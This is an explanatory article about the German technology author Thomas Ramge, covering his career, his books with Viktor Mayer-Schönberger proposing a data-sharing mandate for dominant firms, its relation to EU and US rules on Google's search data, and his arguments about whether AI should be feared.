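# Thomas Ramge: German technology journalist and author on data and AI

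## Who is Thomas Ramge, and how did the career lead to data and AI?

Thomas Ramge is a German nonfiction author, business journalist and podcast host. He has written about 20 books, roughly half of them with co-authors, on subjects including political scandals, artificial intelligence (AI) and, more recently, geoengineering. Readers outside Germany know him mainly for *Who's Afraid of AI?* (2019), a short introduction to the technology, and for two books on data and power, *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data* (2018) and *Access Rules* (2022), both written with the Oxford professor Viktor Mayer-Schönberger. Ramge trained in journalism and the sociology of technology, and he explains and judges AI systems that other people build.

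### Broadcasting and the business press

Ramge comes from Giessen, in the German state of Hesse, and studied in Germany, France and the United States. The fullest account of his early career is *Dr. phil. Thomas Ramge*, a profile from the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research institute on the digital society where he later spent some months. He started as a radio host and television reporter for ARD, Germany's network of regional public broadcasters, and then became a political correspondent for Deutsche Welle TV, part of Germany's international broadcaster. The profile gives no years for either job. He was also a fellow of the Berlin think tank stiftung neue verantwortung and co-founded hartplatzhelden.de, a website for amateur football players and their fans.

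Ramge moved from politics to business as technology correspondent for *brand eins*, a German monthly that builds each issue around one theme and prefers long reportage to market news. Ramge most likely no longer holds the post, although several undated biographies describe it in the present tense. The last mention with a firm date is from 2020, in CAIS's *Dr. Thomas Ramge*, a profile that the Center for Advanced Internet Studies, a German research centre, published for a fellowship that year. The Garamond Agency's *Thomas Ramge*, a literary agent's page, still lists Ramge at the magazine, but the page is unreliable because it prints the magazine's name as "eins" and credits Ramge with "more than a dozen books" in one paragraph and ten in another. Neither Ramge's own website nor the newer biographies mention *brand eins*.

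His role at *The Economist* is also unclear. Hachette Book Group, which published *Reinventing Capitalism*, calls him a "contributing editor" there in its biography, *Thomas Ramge*, as does the literary agency. CAIS lists him as a freelance writer for the paper. Ramge himself says only that *The Economist* has published essays and long pieces of his. Most articles in *The Economist* carry no byline, so an outsider cannot easily count his. "Freelance writer" is the safer description because it fits Ramge's own wording and doesn't imply a staff position.

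### From political history to customer data

Ramge's first books continued his political reporting. *Die großen Politskandale* (2003) told "another history of the Federal Republic" through its great political scandals. *Die Flicks* (2004) covered the money, power and politics of the Flicks, a family of industrialists. The subjects overlap because the Flick company's secret payments to politicians caused one of the largest West German scandals of the 1980s. Ramge lists the book as a bestseller on the chart of the news magazine *Der Spiegel*.

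He then wrote about the economy and how people behave in it. *Nach der Ego-Gesellschaft* (2006) described a new culture of generosity, in which those who give also gain. He wrote *Marke Eigenbau* (2008), roughly "homemade brand", with the writer Holm Friebe. Its subtitle refers to a revolt of the masses against mass production. Friebe and Ramge described people who make and sell their own goods in small numbers, which the internet had made much easier, but technology was not yet the main subject.

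Data became Ramge's subject in 2012, with a book on customer data that he wrote with Björn Bloching and Lars Luck. The German title, *Data Unser*, is a pun on the opening of the Lord's Prayer, and the English title, *In Data We Trust*, also plays on a religious phrase. Ramge counts the book among his "handbooks". It was best suited to managers and marketers, and a direct marketing trade journal reviewed it in 2013. The book argued that customer data were changing the whole economy. In its account, a firm that analyses what its customers buy, search for and click on can make better offers than a rival that relies on instinct and mass advertising, and will sooner or later take that rival's customers.

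Machine learning, a term that matters for all of Ramge's later work, is software that derives its own rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Suppose an online shop sells camping gear. A programmer could write a rule that shows everyone who buys a tent an advertisement for a sleeping bag. With machine learning, the shop instead gives the software its old orders, which show that of 500 customers who bought a tent, 50 later bought a sleeping bag and 200 bought a lamp. The software calculates the shares, 10 percent and 40 percent, and from then on shows tent buyers the lamp. A real system does this for thousands of products at once and also takes into account the season, the price and the customer's earlier purchases.

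The old orders show only what people did before the software recommended anything. Once it starts to recommend, the shop also collects feedback data, which is data on the results of a system's own outputs that is used to improve the system. Suppose the software shows the lamp to 100 tent buyers and 30 click, and it shows a camping stove to another 100 and 45 click. The stove moves up in the recommendations. The shop uses both the clicks and the ignored offers to correct the rule that produced the offers.

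More customers make the estimate more precise, but not in proportion. A click rate measured on 100 people is typically off by four or five percentage points, so the stove's lead could still be partly luck. With 10,000 people, the error falls to about half a point, so a shop with a hundred times as many customers gets an estimate ten times as precise. The central question in Ramge's books with Mayer-Schönberger is how large an advantage this gives the biggest firms.

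Bloching, Luck and Ramge published a second handbook, *Smart Data*, in 2015. Its subtitle promised data strategies "that customers really want" and that really help companies, so the customer's consent had become part of the advice, though the book still took the firm's standpoint. Ten years after *In Data We Trust* told companies to make more of their customer data, *Access Rules* asked lawmakers to make the largest collectors share theirs. Both books assume that such data are worth a great deal, but in the later one Ramge was no longer writing with the collecting companies' interests in view.

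In the years between, he also wrote about subjects other than data. He published a book on design thinking, a method of product development, with Jürgen Erbeldinger in 2013. In 2014 he published a novel about life in large corporations and, with Veit Etzold, a guide for companies on telling their story to investors. He wrote about clever shopping with the journalist Marcus Rohwetter and made an illustrated guide to the economy with the infographics designer Jan Schwochow (both 2016). *Das Digital*, the German edition of *Reinventing Capitalism*, came out in 2017, and *Mensch und Maschine*, the original of *Who's Afraid of AI?*, in 2018. Ramge thus explained business for a living before he wrote about AI, and he came to AI through marketing data.

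Ramge traces his private interest further back, to 1980s computers such as the Commodore. He told the host Jöran Muuß-Merholz about it in *KI und Roboter*, a 2023 podcast episode from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). The internet came along during his studies in the 1990s, and he thinks he first came across the term "artificial intelligence" in those years. He added that the term dates from the 1950s, that the technology has had a long history of ups and downs, and that people had hoped several times before that AI would change a great deal. Speaking a few months into the public excitement over chatbots, he saw a considerable push in the technology but "nothing fundamentally new".

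### The doctorate and the research posts

Ramge holds a doctorate in the sociology of technology from Braunschweig University of Art. The biographies describe its subject as AI-assisted decision-making, but in the bpb podcast Ramge called it the automation of decisions by AI systems. The two differ slightly, because a person still makes the decision when a system only assists. None of these accounts gives a year, but the profiles for two fellowships in 2020 use the title "Dr.", so he had probably finished by then, well after his first books on data and at least a year after *Mensch und Maschine*.

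Both fellowships in 2020 were short. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, Ramge's fellowship there ran from 1 February to 30 April, in a research group on inequality and digital sovereignty. CAIS says it ran until July. The host institute's dates deserve more trust, although an informal extension would explain the difference. Some later author notes, such as the one in The Portobello Bookshop's *rafael laguna de la vera*, give Ramge's title as "Senior Research Fellow", but the institute lists it as "Research Fellow".

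From August to October 2020, Ramge was a fellow at CAIS with a project called "AI vs. Covid?". The project grew out of the first half of that year, when governments had to decide on measures against the pandemic with very little reliable data, and many AI experts and data scientists found their models less useful than they had hoped. Figures on the virus's spread and effects were patchy and often contradictory. Ramge asked under what conditions AI systems and large-scale data analysis would help after the outbreak of a virus, and who could supply the necessary data. As in the camping shop, software that learns from examples is of little use when the examples are few or wrong.

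*Postdigital*, a book from the same year, was more hopeful, at least in its English subtitle, which describes using AI "to fight coronavirus, foster wealth and fuel democracy". According to the Goethe-Institut's *We are basically the last generation*, an interview about writing with digital tools, Ramge asks in the book how people can design and use AI to bring a real benefit. He also filled in a short questionnaire for the institute, which promotes German culture abroad. In his answers, published as *Thomas Ramge*, he named mass manipulation as his worst AI nightmare and wished for an app that "tells me when I give up my autonomy".

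Ramge has a standing affiliation with the Einstein Center Digital Future, a Berlin research centre. The centre announced him as a new associated member in April 2022, and newer biographies call him an associated researcher there. His website uses the word "Fellow", but the affiliation has no stated end, unlike a fellowship of a few months. It does not make him a professor or a full-time member of staff.

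Ramge's newest post, also temporary, is a senior fellowship for 2026/27 at the St.Gallen Collegium, an institute of the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland that gathers a new group of scholars around a theme each year. The Collegium's *Our Fellowships* defines senior fellows as "established professors or intellectuals" with proven expertise in that theme. The call for applications was also open to independent scholars and offered each senior fellow 130,000 Swiss francs before tax for the academic year, which runs from September to May.

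The theme, digital sovereignty, is close to that of the Weizenbaum research group six years earlier. The St.Gallen Collegium's *Digital Sovereignty* treats it largely as a matter of dependence, since a country or company that relies on technology from abroad gives up some of its power to act. Ramge defined the term more practically in the bpb podcast, as the confident and competent use of what technology makes possible, both by society and by individuals. He also worried about dependence, and said that the less technology Europe develops, the less say it has in how that technology turns out.

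### Paid roles beside the writing

Keynote speaking is a substantial part of Ramge's business. He speaks in English, French and German to audiences in Europe, the Middle East, the United States and Asia. His talks build on his recent books and cover AI, innovation, longevity, geopolitics and geoengineering. One speakers' agency, in its profile *Thomas Ramge*, advertises the keynotes as "fact-based and entertaining". He also teaches at the AI Business School in Zurich.

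A Weizenbaum Institute profile from about 2020 lists Ramge as "Chief Explaining Officer" of QuantCo, a German-American company that sells data analysis. Newer biographies leave the title out, so he may no longer hold it. While he did, he had a position with a firm in the business he was writing about. Nothing suggests that QuantCo influenced his books, but readers of his work on the value of data should know about the connection.

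In the second role, which is current, Ramge hosts the fortnightly podcast of SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for leap innovation. A leap innovation (*Sprunginnovation*) is a radical innovation that changes how many people live; Ramge's examples in the bpb podcast include the wheel, the steam engine and penicillin. SPRIND looks for such innovations and finances them. Its founding director, Rafael Laguna de la Vera, wrote *Sprunginnovation* with Ramge, a book about how to bring such innovations about, published in English as *On the Brink of Utopia* (2023). Ramge is therefore a participant in innovation policy, with a view on it and a partner in the agency, rather than an outside reporter.

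### Sales and awards

Ramge says his books have sold more than 2 million copies worldwide. His speakers' agency repeats the number, but it appears to come from him, and no publisher's count supports it.

Almost every biography of Ramge lists his prizes, usually without naming the winning works, and only two of the prizes can be linked to a specific book. *The Global Economy as You've Never Seen It*, the English edition of the infographics book with Schwochow, won the gold medal in economics at the 2019 Axiom Business Book Awards, an American prize, according to the awards' own list of medallists. *Die Stunde der Nashörner*, which Ramge wrote with Ansgar Baums, won the 2026 prize of getAbstract, a Swiss company that sells book summaries.

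That second prize goes by several names. Albanese (2026), in *Recognizing ‘Human’ Contributions, Longlist Revealed for the 26th getAbstract International Book Award*, gives its full name as the getAbstract International Book Award for "Business Impact", which has a German and an international category. *Die Stunde der Nashörner* was one of ten titles on the German longlist in August, and it won in October. The German trade magazine *BuchMarkt* called the prize the "getabstract Business Impact Award" when it reported the winners, while others use only "getAbstract International Book Award". This was Ramge's second prize from getAbstract, after one in 2018.

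The table also gives the rest of the list. Das Progressive Zentrum's profile, *Thomas Ramge*, is one of the fuller sources for it. The Berlin think tank has published Ramge's writing on Germany's use of AI.

| Award | Year | Winning work | Who lists it |
|---|---|---|---|
| getAbstract International Book Award, "Business Impact", German category | 2026 | *Die Stunde der Nashörner* | Longlist in Albanese; winners in *BuchMarkt* |
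| German Essay Prize | 2022 | Not named | Ramge, Das Progressive Zentrum |
| Axiom Business Book Award, gold medal in economics | 2019 | *The Global Economy as You've Never Seen It* | The award's own list of medallists |
| getAbstract International Book Award | 2018 | Not named | Weizenbaum Institute and most others |
| *strategy+business* Best Business Book, technology and innovation | 2018 | Not named; probably *Reinventing Capitalism* | Weizenbaum Institute |
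| Herbert Quandt Media Award | Not given | Not named | Most biographies |
| German Business Book Award | Not given | Not named | Most biographies |
| ADC Award | Not given | Not named | Most biographies; "Gold" in Das Progressive Zentrum |
| Financial Times Business Book Award | Not given | Not named | Ramge |
| Best of Corporate Publishing Award | Not given | Not named | Ramge |

Some of these entries probably overlap. *strategy+business* was a magazine of the consulting firm PwC, so the "PwC" book prize in some biographies is very likely the same honour. Ramge had two books out in English in 2018, and *Reinventing Capitalism* fits a technology category far better than the other, a volume of economic infographics. It is unclear from the biographies whether *Das Digital* or *Mensch und Maschine*, both good candidates, won the 2018 getAbstract prize. Ramge's website lists a "Financial Times"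 award but no German Business Book Award, so the two may be one prize under different names. The "Financial Times" award should not be confused with the London newspaper's Business Book of the Year.

### The recent books

Since 2023 Ramge has moved on from data to other technologies and world politics. *Wollt ihr ewig leben?* (2023, "Do you want to live forever?") and *The End of Ageing* (2025) are about biotechnology that could lengthen human life and what much longer lives would mean for people. In *Dimming the Sun* (2025) he argues for deliberately reflecting some sunlight back into space to keep the planet cooler, a form of geoengineering. *Die Stunde der Nashörner* (2026, "The hour of the rhinos"), written with Baums, is a book for companies on managing the new geopolitical risks.

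## What did Ramge and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argue about data and markets?

Ramge's best-known ideas about data come from his work with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, an Austrian legal scholar and professor of internet governance and regulation at Oxford. In *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data*, they argued that detailed data make markets work much better but also help a few large firms dominate them. They proposed a data-sharing mandate rather than breaking those firms up. The mandate would legally require dominant firms to let others use part of the data they collect.

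Mayer-Schönberger, a former software entrepreneur, had already written a bestseller, *Big Data* (2013), with Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist*. Little is public about how Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge divided the work. In *Book review*, published in the law journal *SCRIPTed*, Li (2018) credits Ramge's first-hand observations and storytelling with much of the book's readability. The mandate may have been mainly Mayer-Schönberger's idea, because he later set it out under his own name in *Regulating the Feedback Effect*, a book chapter that draws on the joint work. But Ramge also signed the joint articles that defend it.

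### Why price loses information

The book begins with how large numbers of people with different skills and wants coordinate their work and trade. A firm coordinates them from the centre. Leonhardt (2018), in *What Data Has Done to Capitalism*, a review for *The New York Times*, gives the standard example of Henry Ford's car company, where information went up through the managers to Ford and decisions came back down. In a market, buyers and sellers each decide for themselves, with no one at the top. They need an easy way to tell one another what they want, and for most of history they have used price.

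Prices are easy to compare, but they leave out almost all other information. In their 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article, *A Big Choice for Big Tech*, Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge describe a customer who hears what an item costs and walks away. The seller can't tell whether the price was too high or the product was wrong. Leonhardt recognised the problem from booking hotels for a family of five. He wanted a suite with two bedrooms and four beds, but hotel search engines made such details hard to find. He chose by price and hoped the room would suit them, though he would have paid a bit more for the right one.

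In a data-rich market, buyers and sellers match on many preferences at once. Someone first has to describe the goods in consistent categories, such as the number of beds in a room. Matching algorithms then compare the offers with what the buyer wants, and machine learning works out preferences that the buyer never stated. In the book's example, software on a buyer's phone shops for a frying pan. It infers from an old order that the buyer has an induction hob, and from a lukewarm review that the coating matters. It searches for a suitable pan, takes the carbon footprint of delivery into account and negotiates a discount. The buyer then confirms with one tap.

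Price does not disappear, as the discount shows. A hotel can use data to learn which families want its last large suite, but if three of them want it for the same night, it still needs a way to decide who gets it. The more modest claim that buyers choose better when they know more than the price has good support. Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge cite studies in which Amazon was rarely the cheapest shop, yet customers valued how easily they found what they needed.

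### Money, firms and jobs

Money pays for things and also carries information, through prices. Ramge and Mayer-Schönberger expected its role in carrying information to shrink, and banks and investors to lose influence as it did. They predicted that finance capitalism would become "as old-fashioned as Flower Power". In *From Money to Data*, a 2018 review in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *Finance & Development*, Michael Schrage of MIT praised the book for taking fundamental economics seriously. His main complaint was its Western bias, since it had little on China, India or Africa, or on countries competing over data. Ramge has since addressed that competition in his work on geopolitical risk.

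The harshest critic was the technology writer Evgeny Morozov. In *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*, published in New Left Review, he argued that Ramge and Mayer-Schönberger had mistaken a new technique for a new economic system. In his view, data firms were hardly replacing large banks, and competition for profit still drove both. JP Morgan's technology budget alone was about $11 billion in 2019, and the bank had bought a leading payments start-up two years earlier. This is a strong objection to the prediction about finance, but it does not weaken the argument about data monopolies, which assumes only that firms seek profit.

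They also expected the traditional firm to lose ground to markets, which could now handle the detailed information that had once given managers an advantage. A firm could respond by automating its decisions or by running itself more like a market, with less hierarchy. Li reads the book as forecasting that centralised firms will eventually fade away. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the *Foreign Affairs* article, in which the most successful data-rich markets belong to giant companies and resemble central planning.

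Ramge and Mayer-Schönberger took seriously the possibility that automation would eliminate many jobs. They proposed to "unbundle" work by treating pay, tasks and the other things a job provides as separable. Better matching of workers to jobs could make pay less decisive in choosing a job, and a basic income could partly replace wages. They also discussed a tax on robots, tax credits tied to retraining, and letting companies pay some of their taxes in data. Carmakers, for example, could hand over anonymised sensor readings that show where roads are dangerous. Li found this chapter poorly connected to the rest of the book.

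### How feedback data lead to a monopoly

Large firms have long been able to produce more cheaply because they spread fixed costs over more sales, and some of their services become more useful as more people join, as with telephones and social networks. Mayer-Schönberger adds a third advantage, the "feedback effect", in which a product improves because more people use it. His standard example is Google's spellchecker. According to Mayer-Schönberger (2025), Google trained it some 20 years ago on the typing errors of billions of users, and no competitor had similar data. Better results attracted more users, who supplied more data.

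Newcomers with better ideas had displaced large market leaders before, as when Google replaced Yahoo and Facebook replaced MySpace. Ramge and Mayer-Schönberger argue that this becomes harder when improvements come from machine learning, because a start-up may have the better idea but lack the data to develop it. This process ends in a data monopoly, in which one firm holds so much feedback data that rivals cannot match its product.

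They also worried that if nearly everyone relies on one company's recommendations, a hidden fault could mislead them all at once, whereas a buyer's mistake in an ordinary market hurts mainly that buyer.

Competition law does little about this, since a firm doesn't break the rules by learning from its own customers. Breaking the firm up could make things worse. If Amazon had to separate its recommendation system from its shop, the system would lose the sales data it learns from, and no rival would get that data. One of the new, smaller companies would probably then become dominant.

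### The data-sharing mandate in numbers

Under the 2018 proposal, every company with more than, say, 10 percent of a market would have to open some of its data to its competitors. The larger its market share, the more data it would have to open. The company would first remove personal identifiers and add notes on what the data mean and where they came from. The data would be selected at random so that the company could not hand over only what was useless. Recipients could not pass the data on. The regulator would only measure market shares and enforce access.

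The article gives no figure for how much data a company would have to share. In a later interview with MIT Technology Review, Mayer-Schönberger suggested up to 3 to 5 percent, but called these figures back-of-the-envelope calculations.

Suppose a market produces a billion feedback records a month. Firm A has 40 percent of the market, firm B has 30 percent, and ten small firms have 3 percent each. Suppose also that a firm above the threshold must share 1 percent of its records for every ten points of market share. A then shares 4 percent of its 400 million records, or 16 million, and B shares 3 percent of its 300 million, or 9 million. The small firms share nothing because they are below the threshold.

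| Firm | Own records | Records received | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 million | 9 million | 409 million | 2% |
| B | 300 million | 16 million | 316 million | 5% |
| Each small firm | 30 million | 25 million | 55 million | 83% |

A had 13 times as many records as a small firm before the exchange and has about 7 times as many afterwards. If errors shrink as they did in the camping shop's click rates, the errors in a small firm's estimates fall by about a quarter and those in A's by only 1 percent. The mandate therefore helps the small firms a good deal but doesn't make them equal to A. A start-up with no customers would gain the most, going from no records to 25 million.

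The idea was not entirely new. Mayer-Schönberger says he expanded on work about search engines by the economist Jens Prüfer and colleagues. *Opening Internet Monopolies to Competition with Data Sharing Mandates* (2019), a brief from the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, contains another version. Some companies already had to share data. When Google bought the airline software company ITA in 2011, the US Justice Department made it keep ITA's travel data available to competitors. Large German insurers must share some of their risk data with smaller ones.

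Li thought the book made a convincing case that data were changing capitalism, but had not worked out its proposals. He asked how the mandate related to data portability, the right of Europeans to take their personal data from one company to another, and how different companies' systems would read each other's data. The *Foreign Affairs* article, published a month after his review, answers the first question by arguing that portability works only if each customer bothers to use it, whereas a mandate does not depend on customers. The answer to the second is less complete. Notes on the data help, but someone still has to decide which details of a search or a purchase every company must record and share.

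### What *Access Rules* added

Ramge and Mayer-Schönberger returned to the subject in *Machtmaschinen* ("power machines", 2020), which appeared in English as *Access Rules* in 2022. The new book was more of a campaign for open data. The fullest review is Alisha Saxena's *Opening the Gates*, in the *Georgetown Public Policy Review*. By her account, large companies would have to give access to all data that the law does not protect as confidential, which is far more than a random slice. Small companies would have to share some of their own data only if they asked for someone else's. Any company that broke the rules would lose its own access. The book also called for governments to publish more of their data.

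They wrote more about how the large technology companies became dominant. Those companies credit their computers, algorithms and brilliant staff, but Ramge and Mayer-Schönberger argue that rivals lack data. They note that anyone can now rent computing power, that academics invented many of the popular algorithms, and that good software for data analysis is free. They also argue that many founders now hope to sell their start-ups to the giants rather than compete with them. In *The Data Boom Is Here* (2022), a joint article, they compare this with the economist Joseph Schumpeter's fear that small innovators would never find enough capital. Venture investors proved him wrong by supplying it, but nobody has supplied small innovators with enough data.

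This account conflicts with Mayer-Schönberger's own chapter, where he suggested that the giants might accept a mandate to open their data because their superior algorithms and skills would keep them ahead. If skill matters that much, opening the data will help rivals less than *Access Rules* claims.

Saxena found the book accessible and its solutions concrete, though she called the authors' views "seemingly utopian". She said she was not very familiar with technology policy, so her review is better evidence of how clearly they wrote than of whether the plan would work.

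Mayer-Schönberger has since used two of the precedents to show that open access can create new industries. The US military lets everyone use its GPS positioning signals, and a settlement in the 1950s made the telephone company AT&T license its transistor patents free to American firms. Neither is a close match. Taxpayers fund GPS, so it is weak evidence about private companies' incentives. A patent describes an invention once, but click data go out of date, so rivals need a constant supply.

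### Privacy, incentives and diminishing returns

Sharing customer data raises privacy concerns. Ramge and Mayer-Schönberger answer that companies would remove personal identifiers first, and that existing privacy law protects people poorly anyway because most of them click "OK" without reading the terms. Mayer-Schönberger told MIT Technology Review that the mandate "isn't solving privacy issues", but he expected it to help search engines that collect less about their users, whose results had been poor for lack of training data. Removing identifiers is the weak point of their answer, because people type their own names, streets and illnesses into search engines, so a query can identify someone even after the account name is removed.

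A second worry is that companies will collect less data if they must share it. Under the 2018 version, a company can keep and use all its data and must open only a small random part. Mayer-Schönberger later added that forced access would reward firms for using data well instead of hoarding it, and that at least 80 percent of the data collected worldwide is never used. This is convincing for clicks, which a search engine records just by operating, but less so for data that costs a lot to gather, such as the street images from Google's camera cars. The much wider duty to share in *Access Rules* makes this problem bigger.

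Diminishing returns are a harder problem. Ramge and Mayer-Schönberger rely on the idea that each new record adds less than the one before, so Amazon would gain little from its competitors' data while they would gain a lot from Amazon's. But if extra data soon stop helping, a giant's collection should not protect it much either. Returns can diminish and a large collection can still protect a giant only where rivals have too little data. A small search engine probably has enough clicks for a common search such as "weather Berlin", but it may have none for a family suite in a small town. The value of sharing depends largely on such rare searches.

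### What the law now requires

The European Union has tried this in practice. Article 6(11) of its Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest online platforms, requires Google to give rival search engines anonymised data on what people search for, see and click. Google opened a programme for this in March 2024, one day before the duty took effect. According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This removed more than 90 percent of distinct queries, including almost all the rare ones. The rest were on average four and a half months old when rivals received them, and few companies bought them.

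The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* opened in January 2026 and ended on 16 July with a decision on how Google must comply. Rivals will get daily records with more precise locations, for up to five years, at a price based on Google's costs rather than its estimate of the data's value. Companies whose AI chatbots offer search can also apply. The explanation fills more than 300 pages, which lends some support to Li's complaint that the book left the technical work undone.

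AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) reported that Google must start sharing search data under the new terms by January 2027. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the decision would expose Europeans' private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation. The European Commission (2026) lets Google check recipients for serious security and data protection risks before sharing data, and may still change the rules on anonymisation. Usefulness and privacy conflict here because the rare searches that rivals need most are also the most likely to identify someone.

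The European duty differs from the mandate that Ramge and Mayer-Schönberger proposed. It covers one service and does not grow with market share, and recipients pay for the data but need not offer any in return. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026), a legal analysis, names Google as the only search company that the law binds.

Ramge says that *Reinventing Capitalism*, which has appeared in 20 languages, "stimulated a worldwide debate on data monopolies". Some politicians took up the idea. Andrea Nahles, then leader of Germany's Social Democrats, backed a similar law, and Morozov reports that Austria's government promoted data sharing during its 2018 EU presidency. There is no evidence that the book led to Article 6(11), and others had proposed sharing search data before it was published.

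In the United States, the duty to share data comes from a court. A federal judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised search, and in 2025 ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Both sides have appealed. Google wants the verdict overturned, while the government wants tougher measures, including an end to Google's payments to Apple and others from search advertising, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). They have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, and are still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the order. If Google wins its appeal, the American duty will probably end. The European duty would remain, because it is based on Google's position in the market and requires no proof of wrongdoing. The duty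 that Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge proposed works the same way.

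## Does Ramge think we should fear AI?

Ramge thinks people should fear AI itself less than the companies, governments and individuals who misuse it. He makes the case in *Who's Afraid of AI?* (2019), the English edition of *Mensch und Maschine* ("Human and Machine"). The German publisher Reclam published the original, a paperback of about a hundred pages, in 2018 and again in 2024. Most of the book explains to lay readers what AI systems can do now. Only the last of its six chapters is about whether machines might one day take power.

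In *The Coming Age of AI*, a 2019 interview with his American publisher, The Experiment, Ramge said that AI systems will not enslave humanity in the foreseeable future. He said human stupidity is much more likely to wipe people out, through nuclear war, dangerous viruses or inaction on climate change. But he thought people should be "wary of humans using AI to manipulate and oppress other humans", which he called a problem for today rather than for future generations.

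### How machines came to make decisions

Ramge is calm about superintelligence, but he takes AI seriously. In *Mensch und Maschine*, Ramge (2018) compares it with powered flight. Inventors had crashed for decades before the Wright brothers took off at Kitty Hawk, and twenty years later there was an aviation industry. He thinks AI has reached the point that flight reached at Kitty Hawk, and his main evidence is the driverless car. In 2004 the US Defense Department offered a million dollars to any team whose vehicle could drive itself 241 kilometres through the Mojave Desert, and the best one got stuck less than a tenth of the way. Eight years later Google reported that its robot cars had covered hundreds of thousands of kilometres in traffic without an accident.

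To show what had changed, he describes a scene on a German motorway. A Tesla on autopilot is doing 130 kilometres an hour in the left lane and coming up on a column of lorries doing 90 in the right lane. The last lorry starts to indicate left. Ramge divides what the car does next into three steps:

- **Recognition.** Cameras and other sensors supply the positions and speeds, and image software identifies the flashing light as the lorry's indicator rather than a lamp at a roadworks.
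- **Insight.** The computer combines the situation with the traffic rules and with data from earlier journeys. The Tesla has right of way, but the data show that lorry drivers sometimes pull out anyway. The software compares the possible responses and picks the one most likely to avoid a crash without losing much time.
- **Action.** The autopilot brakes, sounds the horn or drives on. A simpler assistance system only beeps and leaves the decision to the driver.

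The second step is to calculate probabilities, but the decision also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose lorries pull out in only 2 percent of such cases. The software should probably still slow down, because a crash is so much worse than losing a few seconds. If the car does crash, it reports this to a central computer, and after the next update all the other cars should drive more cautiously in the same situation. Ramge sees this built-in self-correction as the main difference between AI and older software.

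Older software was also limited by what economists call Polanyi's paradox, after the scholar Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. Most people can recognise a neighbour in bad light, but nobody can explain exactly how, so programmers could not turn the skill into rules. Machine learning avoids this problem because people only have to set a goal, such as correctly naming the person in a photograph, and supply examples with the right answers.

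The drawback is that people can't easily work out the rule from the finished system either. The fullest account of the 2024 edition is Zweiffel's 2025 review, *Współdziałanie człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji*, in the Polish journal *Politeja*. According to Zweiffel, Ramge warns that loan-approval software can reproduce something like human prejudice, and discusses "explainable AI", which shows how it arrived at a result.

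### Strong AI and the two extremes

Ramge's book is mainly about weak AI, meaning systems that do particular tasks once thought to need a human mind. He takes the term from the American philosopher John Searle, who contrasted it with strong AI, a machine that really has a mind. Ramge uses "strong AI" more loosely, for machines that might develop a self-image, consciousness and interests of their own. He considers such machines science fiction for now.

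Ramge still wants people to weigh and control the long-term consequences of AI while the technology develops. He writes that society only put up with the consequences of the combustion engine afterwards. He says the prospect of a superintelligence beyond human control could be a more pressing question for humanity than jobs. He answers that AI will not subjugate people "vorerst" ("for now").

In the introduction, Ramge places two well-known thinkers at opposite extremes. He presents Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and Google researcher, as a euphoric who expects AI to solve all the great problems of the age, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as an "apocalyptic" who fears that machines will take over and humanity will end. Ramge remarks that extreme positions attract attention, but he credits both men with getting people interested in AI.

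Pairing Bostrom with Kurzweil is unfair to Bostrom. Kurzweil makes forecasts with dates, whereas Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about what would follow if someone built a superintelligent machine, and how its makers might keep control of it. Even a sceptical retrospective, Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024), credits the book more than any other with turning AI safety from a "silly" concern into a "serious" one. It objects that a great deal would have to go wrong, consistently, for the catastrophe to happen. That is a better reply than calling Bostrom extreme, because it engages with his argument.

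### Ramge's reasons for doubting superintelligence

The 2024 edition came out after ChatGPT, which Ramge added to his list of AI successes. Much else stayed the same. Zweiffel still found the Tesla and the lorry, a forecast that AI could nearly double American growth, and a figure of 700 million Chinese internet users, although China had passed a billion by then. He also found an IBM system that analyses a patient's genome in ten minutes, compared with 160 hours for a doctor. Ramge's answer to whether we should fear AI did not change either. He gives his reasons in the last chapter, which Zweiffel summarises mostly in his own words.

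One reason is that Moore's law, the observation that computer chips double in power about every two years, cannot hold forever, because signals blur once the tracks on a chip become too thin. This is true, but it limits the power of a single chip, not the total computing power a company can use. Suppose that over five years chips become only twice as fast, a company buys 50 times as many of them, and better algorithms need a third of the calculations for the same result. The company can then do the equivalent of 2 × 50 × 3 = 300 times as much as before. Moore's law alone, had it held, would have given it less than six times as much.

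More chips need more electricity, which is already scarce in places. Germany wants to quadruple its AI computing power by 2030, but von Rekowski (2026), in *Zu wenig Strom für KI*, reports that data centres in Frankfurt, Berlin and eastern Germany have asked for several times the available grid capacity. Shortages like this can slow AI down, but they don't show that it must stop short of human ability. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows intelligence on very little power.

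Ramge's next reason is that computers solve known problems but do not identify new ones, and that they struggle where they have no data. He made a similar point later in an interview, Sleek's *Artificial Intelligence as a Creativity Engine*, calling AI a "sparring partner" for ideas in "data-free spaces". Mathematics is a good test of this because an open conjecture has no known proof to learn from. In early November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026), the company's research system used an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run.

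So AI can now reach results that are not in its training data. But people had posed the conjecture, and the proof does not show how well AI can come up with important new questions. Even if AI does this poorly, that gives less protection than Ramge suggests, since a person can always supply the question.

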